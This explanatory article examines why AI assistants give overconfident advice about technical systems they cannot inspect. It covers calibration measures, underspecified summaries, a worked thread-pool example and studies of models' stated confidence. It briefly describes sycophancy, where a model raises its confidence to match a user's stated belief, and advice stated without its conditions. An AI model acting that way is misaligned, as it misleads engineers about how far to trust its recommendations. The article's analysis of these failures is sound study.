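# Overconfident AI advice about technical systems the assistant cannot inspect

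## What it means to ask an AI about a system it has not seen

An AI assistant is a language model that answers questions or gives advice, with or without tools such as web search. Engineers often ask one about a particular technical system, such as which setting to change, why a service is slow, or what caused a fault. Often the assistant cannot inspect the system and works from a summary, meaning whatever description it receives, such as a user's account, a few metrics or an incident report. Its advice can then sound more confident than the summary justifies. Research on software performance shows what good advice depends on, and research on confidence in language models shows how far to believe an assistant that sounds sure.

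### An everyday request

Suppose an engineer runs an online shop on PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. The engineer tells an assistant that the database handles 1,200 requests per second, that the average response time has risen from 80 to 400 milliseconds, and that the processor is 95% busy, then asks which setting to change. The assistant might recommend raising `shared_buffers`, which sets how much memory the database uses to cache data, to 16 gigabytes.

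The terms workload, throughput, latency and bottleneck recur in exchanges like this one. Their definitions here follow Canini's university lecture *Reasoning about System Performance*.

- A configuration option is a setting that changes how software behaves without changing its code; `shared_buffers` is one.
- The workload is the input or load that a system receives, here the shoppers' requests.
- Throughput is the amount of work a system completes per unit of time, here 1,200 requests per second.
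- Latency, or response time, is how long one operation takes, including any time it waits in a queue.
- A bottleneck is a resource that limits the performance of the system.
- Profiling means measuring where a running program spends its time or memory.

The engineer's three metrics reveal less about the system than they seem to. Millsap points out in *Thinking Clearly about Performance* that nobody can work out response time from throughput alone. A system that completes 1,000 tasks per second may spend a thousandth of a second on each, or it may have 1,000 parallel channels that each take a full second. The engineer supplied both figures but not a profile, which would show how the 400 milliseconds divide up. In Millsap's example, calls that fetch data from a database account for 70.8% of a task's 2,468 seconds. The breakdown matters because a remedy can save no more time than the part it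 improves takes up, so speeding up something that accounts for 5% of the response time saves 5% at most.

The 95% processor figure is ambiguous too, because a processor counts as busy even while it stalls waiting for memory (Gregg, *Systems Performance*, 2013, Pearson sample chapter). A faster processor would help if most of that time is spent computing, but might do very little if most of it is spent waiting.

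### What the assistant has and what it lacks

The assistant has general knowledge from its training, which can be extensive for popular software. *Prompting for Performance* (Spieker, Matricon and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may have been trained on large amounts of documentation, forum discussion and articles about configuring such software. The assistant also has the summary, and perhaps documents it retrieves while answering, such as the current manual, which can correct an out-of-date default. But the engineer is asking about one particular copy of the software, and the manual describes only the product in general.

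The assistant cannot access the running system, so it cannot profile the database or try a setting and measure the latency. It has a single number for the workload, but not the mix of reads and writes. It also lacks the system's history, such as a new release on the day the slowdown began or a colleague's failed attempt at the same change last spring.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) found signs of this gap in a related task, detecting when software departs from its recorded design decisions. Decisions specific to infrastructure and deployment accounted for 42% of the models' errors. Classified by cause, 28% of the errors came from failing to infer implicit or missing context. The errors cluster, as one would expect, around facts about a particular environment, but the 42% figure depends partly on how many decisions of each kind the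 test contained, and checking a past decision is not the same task as recommending a new one.

### Facts about software and advice about a system

If the engineer asks what `shared_buffers` does, the same answer is correct for every server that runs the same version of PostgreSQL. But whether a recommendation to choose one action over others is good depends on what happens on the particular system. "Raise `shared_buffers` to 16 gigabytes" is neither right nor wrong until somebody specifies the server. Gregory Smith's *PostgreSQL 9.0 High Performance* (2010) describes some applications that benefit from a very large allocation and others that suffer spikes of activity at checkpoints, when the database writes its changed data to disk.

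Lesoil, Acher and colleagues (2021), in *Input Sensitivity on the Performance of Configurable Systems*, measured how often such reversals occur. They ran eight programs under many configurations and on many inputs, collecting nearly two million measurements. One of the programs was x264, which compresses video. Turning on its `mbtree` option raised the bitrate (the amount of data per second of video) for a group made up mostly of action footage such as sports, but lowered it for a group of large, high-resolution videos. An engineer who wants small files would therefore turn the option off for the action footage and on for the high-resolution videos.

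Borrowing somebody else's settings can reduce performance considerably. Lesoil and colleagues compared the best configuration for each input with the best configuration for some other input. They left out the database SQLite, whose many separate measures would have dominated the average, and found that the matched configuration performed 1.38 times as well on average. In the most extreme case, extracting the images from one file with poppler, a library that processes PDFs, took ten times as long with a borrowed configuration as with the fastest.

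General advice sometimes works. For the compiler gcc, the image tool ImageMagick and the compression tool xz, the ranking of configurations hardly changed from one input to the next. The blog post *shared buffers is not a sensitive setting* estimates that giving `shared_buffers` a quarter of the system's memory, up to 32 gigabytes, gets more than 95% of PostgreSQL systems 90% of the way to their best performance. But it also reports gains from cutting the setting to as little as 2 gigabytes on a server with a very high rate of writes. The rate of writes may therefore change which action is best for the engineer's shop, and a summary of the system is enough to make the choice only if it settles every fact that could change it.

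Spieker and colleagues make the same distinction in their tests of language models. They treat naming a program's most influential options as a generic task that needs no particular input. When they ask a model to recommend a configuration, they describe the input and score the configuration by the performance it achieves.

### How advice conveys confidence

An assistant can convey confidence through a stated probability, through its wording, or by committing to one option with no conditions attached.

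A stated probability ("I am 90% sure") is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare it with recorded outcomes. Wording is harder to check. One approach is to assign probabilities to phrases in advance. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had models choose from ten phrases, with "Likely" standing for a probability of 0.6 to 0.7 and "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1. Another is to have a second model score how decisive a passage sounds, from 0 to 1, as *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) did after comparing candidate scorers with people's ratings of common hedges. Neither approach makes a model's own choice of hedge precise. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that the levels of confidence behind a model's different hedges are generally hard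 to tell apart, so an assistant's "probably" and "possibly" may mean much the same thing.

Overconfidence is easier to overlook when advice leaves out its conditions. "Set `shared_buffers` to 16 gigabytes" doesn't state a confidence level, but it implies that nothing the engineer left out would matter. For the same setting, the PostgreSQL documentation suggests 25% of memory as "a reasonable starting value" for a dedicated database server with at least 1 gigabyte, and notes that larger settings are effective for some workloads. A condition such as "If this machine runs only the database, start at 25%" sounds firm but gives the engineer a fact to check first, which a modest hedge like "You might try 16 gigabytes" does not.

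These signals can disagree with one another and with what goes on inside the model. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measures the percentage and the verbal hedge separately, alongside the model's internal probabilities and the consistency of its answers over ten attempts. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared self-reported confidence with internal probability in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On classification tasks the correlation averaged only 0.135, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users see only the text.

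### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. If an assistant is well calibrated, the answers to which it assigns 80% are right 80% of the time. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, define overconfidence as a simple difference:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right

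Suppose an assistant gives 100 recommendations at 90% confidence and 70 prove right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. For comparison, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly on knowledge and reasoning questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points.

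Calibration is measured across many answers. One failed recommendation is weak evidence of poor calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated assistant fails one time in ten when it states 90% confidence. Averages can hide errors that cancel. Suppose an assistant makes 50 recommendations at 90% confidence and 50 at 50%, and 70% are right in each half. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the measured overconfidence is zero, although the assistant is 20 points overconfident in the first half and 20 points underconfident in the second. Researchers therefore often also report expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence and average the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each, which gives 20 points in this example.

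Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that such measures need only two inputs per answer, a confidence score and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. An answer key supplies that judgment for a quiz question, but there is no key for a recommendation. If latency drops after the engineer raises `shared_buffers`, that does not prove the advice was right, because a different change might have reduced it more, or the evening rush might have ended. To find out, somebody has to try the alternatives on that server under a comparable load.

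### Telling good answers from bad ones

An assistant can be calibrated on average and still not help an engineer decide which of its recommendations to check. Suppose it makes 100 recommendations, each with 70% confidence, and 70 prove right, so its calibration is perfect. Suppose also that the summary it was given contained the facts that mattered for 50 of them, of which 48 were right, and left those facts out for the other 50, of which only 22 were right. The engineer sees 70% on all 100, so the confidence figure doesn't show which 50 most need checking.

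AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the missing ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that a warning score, which can be low stated confidence, ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, an assistant might make two right recommendations, at 90% and 70% confidence, and two wrong ones, at 80% and 60%. These form four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in every pair except the one that matches the wrong answer at 80% with the right one at 70%, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Ties count as half, so the assistant that always states 70% scores 0.5.

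An assistant can also be overconfident even when its confidence scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. If it gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but if half its answers are wrong, its average confidence is 47 points higher than its accuracy. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a similar pair of toy cases to argue that researchers should evaluate calibration and discrimination together.

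Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking should take priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable and less useful in deployment, because it ignores whether stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) favors AUROC because self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale, which doesn't affect a ranking. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, also give priority to separating right answers from wrong ones. A ranking helps an engineer choose which of ten suggestions to test first, but deciding whether to risk an untested change on a live shop requires a calibrated probability.

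Yona and colleagues also illustrate what AUROC values mean in practice. Published results on factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, at an AUROC of 0.71, withholding the least confident answers until the error rate fell from 25% to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct answers.

### Overconfidence and its neighbours

A recommendation can be wrong without being overconfident. If an assistant is 60% confident in each of its recommendations, four in ten should be wrong. An assistant can also be overconfident when most of its advice is good, as in the batch with the 20-point gap, where 70 of 100 recommendations were right.

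Inventing facts is a different problem from overconfidence. If the assistant tells the engineer to change an option that PostgreSQL does not have, the engineer can catch the mistake by checking the manual. But the advice to raise `shared_buffers` can be overconfident even if everything it says about the software is true, and the manual won't reveal that. Yona and colleagues propose to reserve "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, for errors that lack a suitable hedge. That suits factual questions, but for advice on settings it seems better to keep invention and overconfidence separate, since the engineer can correct an invented fact by looking it up but often has to measure the system to correct overconfident advice.

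Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users to please them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe models that adjust their confidence towards what the user believes. An assistant is being sycophantic if it becomes surer of `shared_buffers` because the engineer adds "I'm fairly sure it's memory", when it still has only the same three metrics. Sycophancy can produce overconfidence, but an assistant can be just as overconfident with a user who has expressed no view.

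To lie, a speaker must assert something it takes to be false and intend to mislead, so a wrong or overconfident answer is not necessarily a lie. Yona and colleagues distinguish what a model says from what it "believes", and call errors made with real internal confidence "honest mistakes". Even a mismatch between the two does not establish a lie. The weak correlation that Zhang and colleagues measured came from routine classification tasks, where a poor ability to report internal confidence would explain it without any intention to deceive.

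## When a summary is too thin to settle the decision

The engineer with the slow online shop left out the write rate, the profiling results and much else. Most omissions from a summary are harmless, but an omission matters when the missing fact would change the advice.

### Sufficient summaries and decisive facts

A summary is sufficient for a decision when the same action is best in every system that fits it. To put this in symbols, let S be the set of systems that fit the summary, and let u(a, x) measure how well system x does after action a. The summary is sufficient if there is an action a* such that

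u(a*, x) ≥ u(a, x) for every available action a and every system x in S.

A fact about the system is decisive if it would change which action is best. If the summary is not sufficient, no single action is best throughout S, so the summary is missing at least one decisive fact.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives a similar definition for puzzles with one right answer. Each puzzle has variables, constraints that link them and some known values. It is underspecified if these do not determine the target variable, and a "sufficient set" is any set of variables whose values would determine it. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The puzzle is "1-sufficient" because the starting number alone is a sufficient set. An engineer can choose the best setting from a summary that is too thin to predict the result, because two servers with quite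 different latencies can have the same best setting.

Li and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from ambiguity. "Make the server faster" is ambiguous because it could mean more requests per second or less time per request. An engineer can remove the ambiguity by explaining the goal, but the request is still underspecified if it leaves out a fact about the server needed to choose how to reach that goal.

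Under this definition, a summary can be too thin even when the options nearly tie. If two settings perform within 1% of each other in every system that fits the summary, the summary may not show which is best, but the engineer loses almost nothing by choosing either. In practice, it is often enough for one action to come close to the best in all of those systems.

### Two servers with the same numbers

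Suppose two web servers each have 32 worker threads, and each thread handles one request at a time. Monitoring shows the same figures for both servers: all 32 threads are busy, the server completes 40 requests per second, each request takes 0.8 seconds, and the processor is 10% busy. Both owners ask an assistant whether to increase the number of threads to 128.

When every thread is busy, one formula links three of these figures:

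throughput = threads / time per request

A thread that takes 0.8 seconds per request completes 1.25 requests per second, so 32 threads complete 40. Any one of the summary's three figures (time per request, thread count and total requests per second) can be calculated from the other two, so the third adds no information.

In server A, each request spends nearly all of its 0.8 seconds waiting for a remote service, such as a payment provider, that has spare capacity. Extra threads don't lengthen that wait, so 128 threads complete about 128 / 0.8 = 160 requests per second. If processor use rises in proportion to throughput, it reaches only about 40%.

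Each request in server B must hold one shared lock for 25 milliseconds. Only one thread can hold the lock at a time, so the server can complete at most 1 / 0.025 = 40 requests per second, however many threads it has. Rearranging the formula gives the time per request as threads / throughput, which is 32 / 40 = 0.8 seconds now and would be 128 / 40 = 3.2 seconds after the change, because the 96 extra threads would only wait for the lock.

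| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| 32 threads: requests per second | 40 | 40 |
| 32 threads: seconds per request | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 128 threads: requests per second | about 160 | 40 |
| 128 threads: seconds per request | about 0.8 | 3.2 |

These figures assume that enough requests are waiting to keep every thread busy. Myers, in *Bounds on Performance*, derives the general rule. With N requests in progress and no pauses between them,

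throughput ≤ the smaller of N / D_total and 1 / D_max

where D_total is the time a request would take with no queueing, and D_max is the time it needs at the bottleneck. N / D_total limits server A, so more threads help. 1 / D_max limits server B, so they don't. The two limits meet at N = D_total / D_max. If a request on server B would take 100 milliseconds with no queueing, including its 25 milliseconds in the lock, they meet at four threads. At best, then, four threads could already complete 40 requests per second, and the other 28 mostly wait.

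Server B may even need fewer threads, the opposite of the change its owner has in mind. *Investigating thread starvation issues*, from the documentation for the .NET threading library vs-threading, lists reducing concurrency, perhaps to one operation at a time, as one remedy when threads compete for a lock. With fewer threads, each request would spend less time inside the server, but any backlog would wait outside it.

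IBM's *Thread Pools*, a guide to tuning the company's application server, says that a nearly full pool means either that the pool is too small or that a bottleneck is blocking some of the requests. It also says that an operator who is not reaching a target level of processor use can increase the pool. Both servers are at 10% processor use, so an assistant that passed on this rule of thumb would recommend more threads to both owners. The guide adds that processor use will stop rising if the bottleneck is elsewhere, but server B's owner would learn that only by adding threads.

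Measuring where the busy threads wait, and for how long, distinguishes server A from server B. Gregg's *Off-CPU Analysis* describes how to do this. A tracer records when each thread leaves the processor and when it returns, along with its stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to the wait. On server A, most of the waiting time would appear under a network call, and on server B, under the lock. In Gregg's demonstration, the archiving program `tar` ran for 50.8 seconds but used the processor for less than 13. A trace of its waits showed 18.4 seconds spent reading files from disk and only 0.2 seconds apparently spent on locks.

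Even stack traces may not show whether a remote service has spare capacity. Temporal's *Troubleshoot Worker capacity*, a guide for software that runs background tasks, warns that if tasks are waiting on an overloaded service, running more of them at once makes the overload worse. A hypothetical server C, whose threads wait on a remote service that can handle only 40 requests per second, would report the same metrics as server A. Its stack traces could look the same too, but it would gain nothing from 128 threads. The owner therefore has to find out the remote service's spare capacity some other way, because the decision depends on it.

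### The ceiling on accuracy

Leave server C aside, and suppose that 70% of the systems that fit the summary are like A and 30% are like B. Their owners send the same text, so an adviser who has only the text has no way to treat them differently. Recommending 128 threads every time is right in 70% of cases. An adviser who varies the answer at random, recommending 128 threads with probability p, is right with probability

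0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest at p = 1, where it equals 0.7. In general, the ceiling is the share of fitting systems in which the most often best action is best. The adviser's skill does not appear in the formula.

An assistant that states 95% confidence in these cases is therefore overconfident by at least 25 percentage points, even though it may well be right about a particular server. Every owner sends the same text, so any difference in confidence between replies is unrelated to whether the server is like A or like B, and low confidence is no better than chance at showing which recommendations to check.

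In practice, nobody knows the share is exactly 70%. The share also depends on which systems one counts, since servers whose owners ask for help may differ from servers in general. An experienced adviser can estimate the share better, which makes the stated confidence more accurate but does not raise the ceiling.

More information raises the ceiling. If the owner mentions that the slow page is the checkout, which charges cards through an outside provider, perhaps 90% of the systems that fit the longer summary are like A. A skilled adviser may also notice clues that a weaker one misses, such as the name of a library known for its locks. But an adviser who has used everything in the text needs a new fact to do better. In the two-server case, a reliable answer to "What are the threads waiting for?" raises the ceiling from 70% to 100%.

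### Missing facts and missing knowledge

An assistant might give server B's owner bad advice because it doesn't know that a shared lock limits throughput. A better model or a good textbook can fill that gap in general knowledge. Or the assistant might understand locks but not know that this server has one. Training on public documents won't reveal what happens inside a private server, so someone has to inspect the server.

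Researchers usually divide uncertainty into epistemic, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with learning, and aleatoric, which comes from chance and remains. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) argues that uncertainty caused by an incomplete request fits neither category well. For example, whether Server B has a lock is not a matter of chance, and the assistant could find out by asking one question but not through further training. The paper also points out that a table of data can lack only a limited number of columns, while a user could leave out any amount of context.

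The distinction affects what the assistant should do next. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an assistant should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and look up the answer or defer to someone else when it doesn't know a fact. For the two servers, the assistant can look up how a thread pool works, but it has to ask the owner what the threads are waiting for.

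A model's general knowledge can sometimes make up for a thin text. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models answering questions from retrieved passages got many right even when the passages did not contain enough information. Such results are a poor guide to advice about private systems, because a model may have learned the answer to a factual question in training but can only guess about a lock on a private server.

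When a fact is missing, a better model can still help by recognizing the gap. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested this on logic puzzles with up to four facts removed. The models judged only 0.6% of the incomplete puzzles to be complete, but they often failed to identify which facts would settle the answer.

### When nothing in the text looks missing

An assistant that understands thread pools can see that "all threads busy" has more than one explanation, but other summaries give it no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Suppose an engineer asks whether it is safe to restart the standby database during the day. A standby is usually a copy that takes over if the main database fails, so restarting it should not affect users. But in this company the standby also answers every product search. Nobody writes that down because everyone on the team knows it, so the question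 looks complete to the assistant.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, November 2026) examines errors of this kind. In one example, a distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in Exhibit A, and another clause tells the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Under the definition, the distributor does not have to report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra got this right when it was also given the definition, but wrong when it was given only the reporting clause, which does not suggest that the word has a narrow meaning.

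The researchers asked models four-option multiple-choice questions, first without the local definition and then with it. Their most controlled set uses invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. It includes common words with new meanings, made-up words, and words with their usual meanings. Other questions come from commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities and the documentation of a decentralized cryptocurrency exchange. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Later runs used V4.1 Flash instead of V4 Flash.

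The GPT models almost always applied a definition when they were given one. On 1,244 human-written questions whose prompts give a word a new meaning, GPT-5.6-terra followed the new meaning 95.0% of the time and GPT-6-astra 99.8%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63.0% of the time. When the researchers removed the new meaning, both GPT models used the usual one on about 98% of the questions.

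Without definitions, errors on 456 questions from the invented vocabularies depended heavily on the type of term:

| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash: wrong answers | GPT-6-astra: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common words with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Made-up words | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Words in their usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The models made more errors on common words with a new meaning than on made-up words, which fits Wu and Xiao's explanation that models fall back on the usual reading. GPT-6-astra, the stronger model, had an error rate 72% lower than DeepSeek's on words in their usual meaning and half as high on made-up words, but only 17% lower on common words with a new meaning. This is what we would expect if greater ability improves general knowledge but cannot supply a missing definition. The comparison is rough because it involves only two models, and GPT-6-astra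 made only six errors on words in their usual meaning.

Asking again often produced the same mistake. DeepSeek V4 Flash first answered 761 questions from the invented vocabularies and got 229 wrong. The researchers then drew ten more answers to each question, with some randomness. For 93 of the 229 errors, or 41%, all ten repeated the same wrong answer. A majority vote left 62% of the errors uncorrected, and 65% of the errors on common words with a new meaning.

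The model's confidence gave little more warning. The researchers tried three signals on the 456 questions: how much the ten answers disagreed, the entropy of the answers (how evenly they spread over the four options), and how low the model's stated confidence was. All three had an AUROC of about 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. On common words with a new meaning, disagreement and entropy both scored 0.557 and stated confidence scored 0.463, none clearly different from chance. This resembles the case of the two servers, since a model that has never seen the definition has little basis for lowering its confidence when the definition matters.

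Confidence became more useful once the models had the missing information. Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that reports its own confidence, scored an AUROC of 0.643 on the invented vocabularies without definitions and 0.815 with short explanations drawn from the source. On contract questions, its AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.868. But the explanations also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the improvement may not come entirely from better judgment of its own answers.

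Asking a second model is not much of a safeguard either. DeepSeek V4 Flash was also wrong in 78% of the cases GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two assistants that agree about the standby database may both be relying on the usual meaning of "standby".

### Supplying the definition

The definition itself repaired most of the errors on the invented vocabularies. Wu and Xiao gave DeepSeek V4 Flash three kinds of help with the same 761 questions:

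| Help given | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | – | – |
| Definition from the source | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| Explanation that a model wrote from the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| The model's own guess at the meaning | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

The researchers got the guess by telling the model which field the term came from and asking it to explain the term without seeing the source. The guess introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. So asking an assistant to state its assumptions doesn't make them true, though it may make them easier for an engineer to check.

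Some of the gain from real definitions could have come from matching words, because the right option often shared wording with the explanation. The researchers therefore looked separately at 180 questions where a simple check found no such overlap. On those questions, the source definition raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%, while the model's own guess lowered it to 54.4%.

Errors on real contracts were harder to fix. On 1,500 questions, adding the contract's definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%. The definitions fixed 163 of the original 320 errors but made 83 right answers wrong. A definition can refer to another part of the document, and in one case the answer depended on an exhibit missing from the published contract. Retrieval also often failed to find the definition. In the researchers' tests, only 29% to 44% of the sets of retrieved passages included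 the relevant one.

The reliability of these figures depends on the answer keys, which a model drafted from the sources. Two other models checked 20 questions from each set. Both supported the key for 18 questions on the invented vocabularies and 13 on contracts, but for only 3 on Reddit and 5 on the exchange. Wu and Xiao treat the Reddit and exchange sets as exploratory because the sources for those sets often allow more than one answer. One of the researchers also reviewed 27 questions, chosen mainly because the checking models had disagreed about them, and judged 14 to be invalid or unsupported by the source. Removing those 14 did not change the count of 93 repeated errors, but most keys remain unchecked.

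The evidence is strongest for the invented vocabularies, where the researchers controlled the meanings. It shows that models can make stable errors when a local meaning is missing, but not how often this happens to real users. The models also had to choose an option, so the experiment does not show whether they would otherwise have asked a question.

### Why experts can advise from summaries

Doctors and database specialists also often give useful advice about things they have not seen, but they too are limited by the summary they are given, as *Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (2013) illustrates. The study took place at a Denver hospital where doctors often ask colleagues for informal advice. For each of 47 patients, one doctor gave advice based on a colleague's account, and could ask questions but not check the medical record. A different doctor then examined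 the patient on the same day without knowing what was said in that conversation.

The account was wrong or incomplete for 24 of the 47 patients. The examination changed the care of 22 of those 24, compared with 6 of the other 23, and all ten major changes followed faulty accounts. The advising doctors had asked at least three questions in 39 of the 47 cases, but neither the number of questions nor the doctor's sense that a full consultation was needed predicted which accounts were faulty. The study is small, and the two doctors themselves judged whether each account was complete, but it suggests that asking questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because a colleague can't pass on a fact that he or she doesn't know.

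Experts often do better by controlling what goes into the summary. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Guide to reporting problems* tells people who want help to supply the exact version, any changed settings, the operating system and anything unusual in the logs, plus hardware details for performance questions. It asks for exact command output and error text, and warns that helpers who lack data may guess and give "off-target answers". A standard list like this has an advantage over waiting for the adviser to feel unsure, because it asks for the facts even when nothing seems to be missing.

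Experts can also say that a summary is inadequate, or arrange to see the case for themselves. In *A web-based telemedicine system for low-resource settings 13 years on*, 30% of the specialists who replied to a survey said the information they received was inadequate, mostly because it lacked clinical details or test results. Written summaries worked better in an Ontario service that let family doctors ask specialists about long COVID. *The Utilization of Electronic Consultations (eConsults) to Address Emerging Questions* reports that the doctors received good advice on a new or additional course of action in 59% of 268 cases and confirmed their existing plan in another 35%. Only 24% of the cases still needed an in-person referral. These are the family doctors' own ratings, and they don't show how the patients fared.

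General knowledge is enough when the missing facts could not change the choice. Lesoil and colleagues found that configurations of the compression tool xz rank much the same from input to input, so an assistant can recommend settings for it with some confidence.

Sometimes the assistant can choose advice that the summary does support. The four metrics aren't enough to decide whether to add threads, but finding out what the threads are waiting for is a sensible next step on both servers. The assistant can also give conditional advice, recommending more threads if they wait on a remote service with spare capacity, or shortening the time each request holds the lock if they queue for one. On server B, cutting that time from 25 to 12.5 milliseconds would raise the lock's limit from 40 to 80 requests per second.

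## Whether a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy

An engineer who cannot tell whether a summary is sufficient might treat low confidence from the assistant as a warning. This works only if the assistant's confidence falls when its answers get worse. Michael and colleagues found that 11 models were overconfident by 9 percentage points on average, and they also measured how this gap changes with question difficulty.

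### Eleven models on six sets of questions

The researchers registered their main analyses before running the study, which left them less room to pick a striking result afterwards. They tested five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4), and six chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1).

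Four of the question sets were ordinary tests: science trivia (SciQ), true-or-false trivia (BoolQ), reading passages from the SAT, and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the fifth, HaluEval, the models rated prepared answers, nearly half of which were false. The researchers wrote the sixth, LifeEval. The table shows average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the models. A negative number means underconfidence.

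| Question set | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading | −14 | −16 | −22 | −6 |
| SciQ | −5 | −5 | −15 | −2 |
| BoolQ | +8 | +8 | −3 | +14 |
| LifeEval | +5 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| HaluEval | +24 | +44 | +2 | +8 |
| LSAT puzzles | +50 | +26 | −15 | +1 |

Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident depends largely on how hard the test is for that model. GPT-4o solved 36% of the LSAT puzzles but stated 86% confidence, while GPT-o3 solved 97% and stated only 82%. People also tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The LSAT figures come from just 86 puzzles, because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form.

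LifeEval varies the difficulty and leaves the type of question alone. A typical item says that an American man has lived to at least 25, asks for his age at death, and asks how likely the guess is to fall within 5 years of the truth. Other items change the sex, the minimum age or the margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables then give the true probability for a guess k and a margin r:

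probability = the sum of S(i) × q(i) over all ages i from k − r to k + r

Here S(i) is the chance that someone who has reached the minimum age lives to age i, and q(i) is the chance of dying at age i.

With a 1-year margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest items to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points but confidence rose by only 46, so confidence was too high on the hardest items and too low on the easiest.

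*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found the worst overconfidence where accuracy was low and the probabilities the model assigned were spread over several answers. On easier tests, stated confidence was often no worse calibrated than those probabilities.

The reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5% and their accuracy was 54.2%, while the chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. Some of that advantage may come from memory. An automated judge found strong signs of specific life-table figures in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from GPT-o3. The hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues looked only at responses without such signs.

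### From exam questions to a particular server

None of these tests asked for advice about a real system, so applying their results to one means extrapolating from exam-style tasks. The closest match is LifeEval, which gives only a person's sex and minimum age, so even the best possible guesses would be right just 56.8% of the time on average. The 70% limit for the two web servers is the same kind of ceiling. Most of the models came within a few points of 56.8% accuracy, but the chat models' confidence was well above that.

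If an assistant's confidence changes as little in response to a missing fact as it does to a narrow margin, the assistant will tend to be overconfident when a summary of a system leaves out too much. It may also be underconfident about what the PostgreSQL setting `shared_buffers` does, even though any good manual explains it.

Real requests could be worse than LifeEval in this respect. A LifeEval question states its margin, which shows how difficult it is, and the life tables are public. The question about restarting the standby database gave no sign that anything was missing, and there is no published table of how often a full thread pool is waiting for a lock. However, Michael and colleagues required an answer and a number, while an assistant replying freely can attach a condition or ask a question instead.

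### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. If the options are "A: more threads" and "B: fewer threads", the probability the model gives to the token "A" is its token confidence in that answer. For longer answers, researchers combine the probabilities of all the tokens, often with a geometric mean so that length alone does not lower the score.

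Another signal is how often a model gives the same answer when researchers repeat the question, as Wu and Xiao did. If the replies use different words, researchers can group them by meaning and measure how widely they spread across the groups, a measure called semantic entropy.

A model generates its stated confidence, whether a number or a phrase, token by token like the rest of its reply, so it need not match the token probability or the rate of agreement among repeated answers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication instead of real uncertainty.

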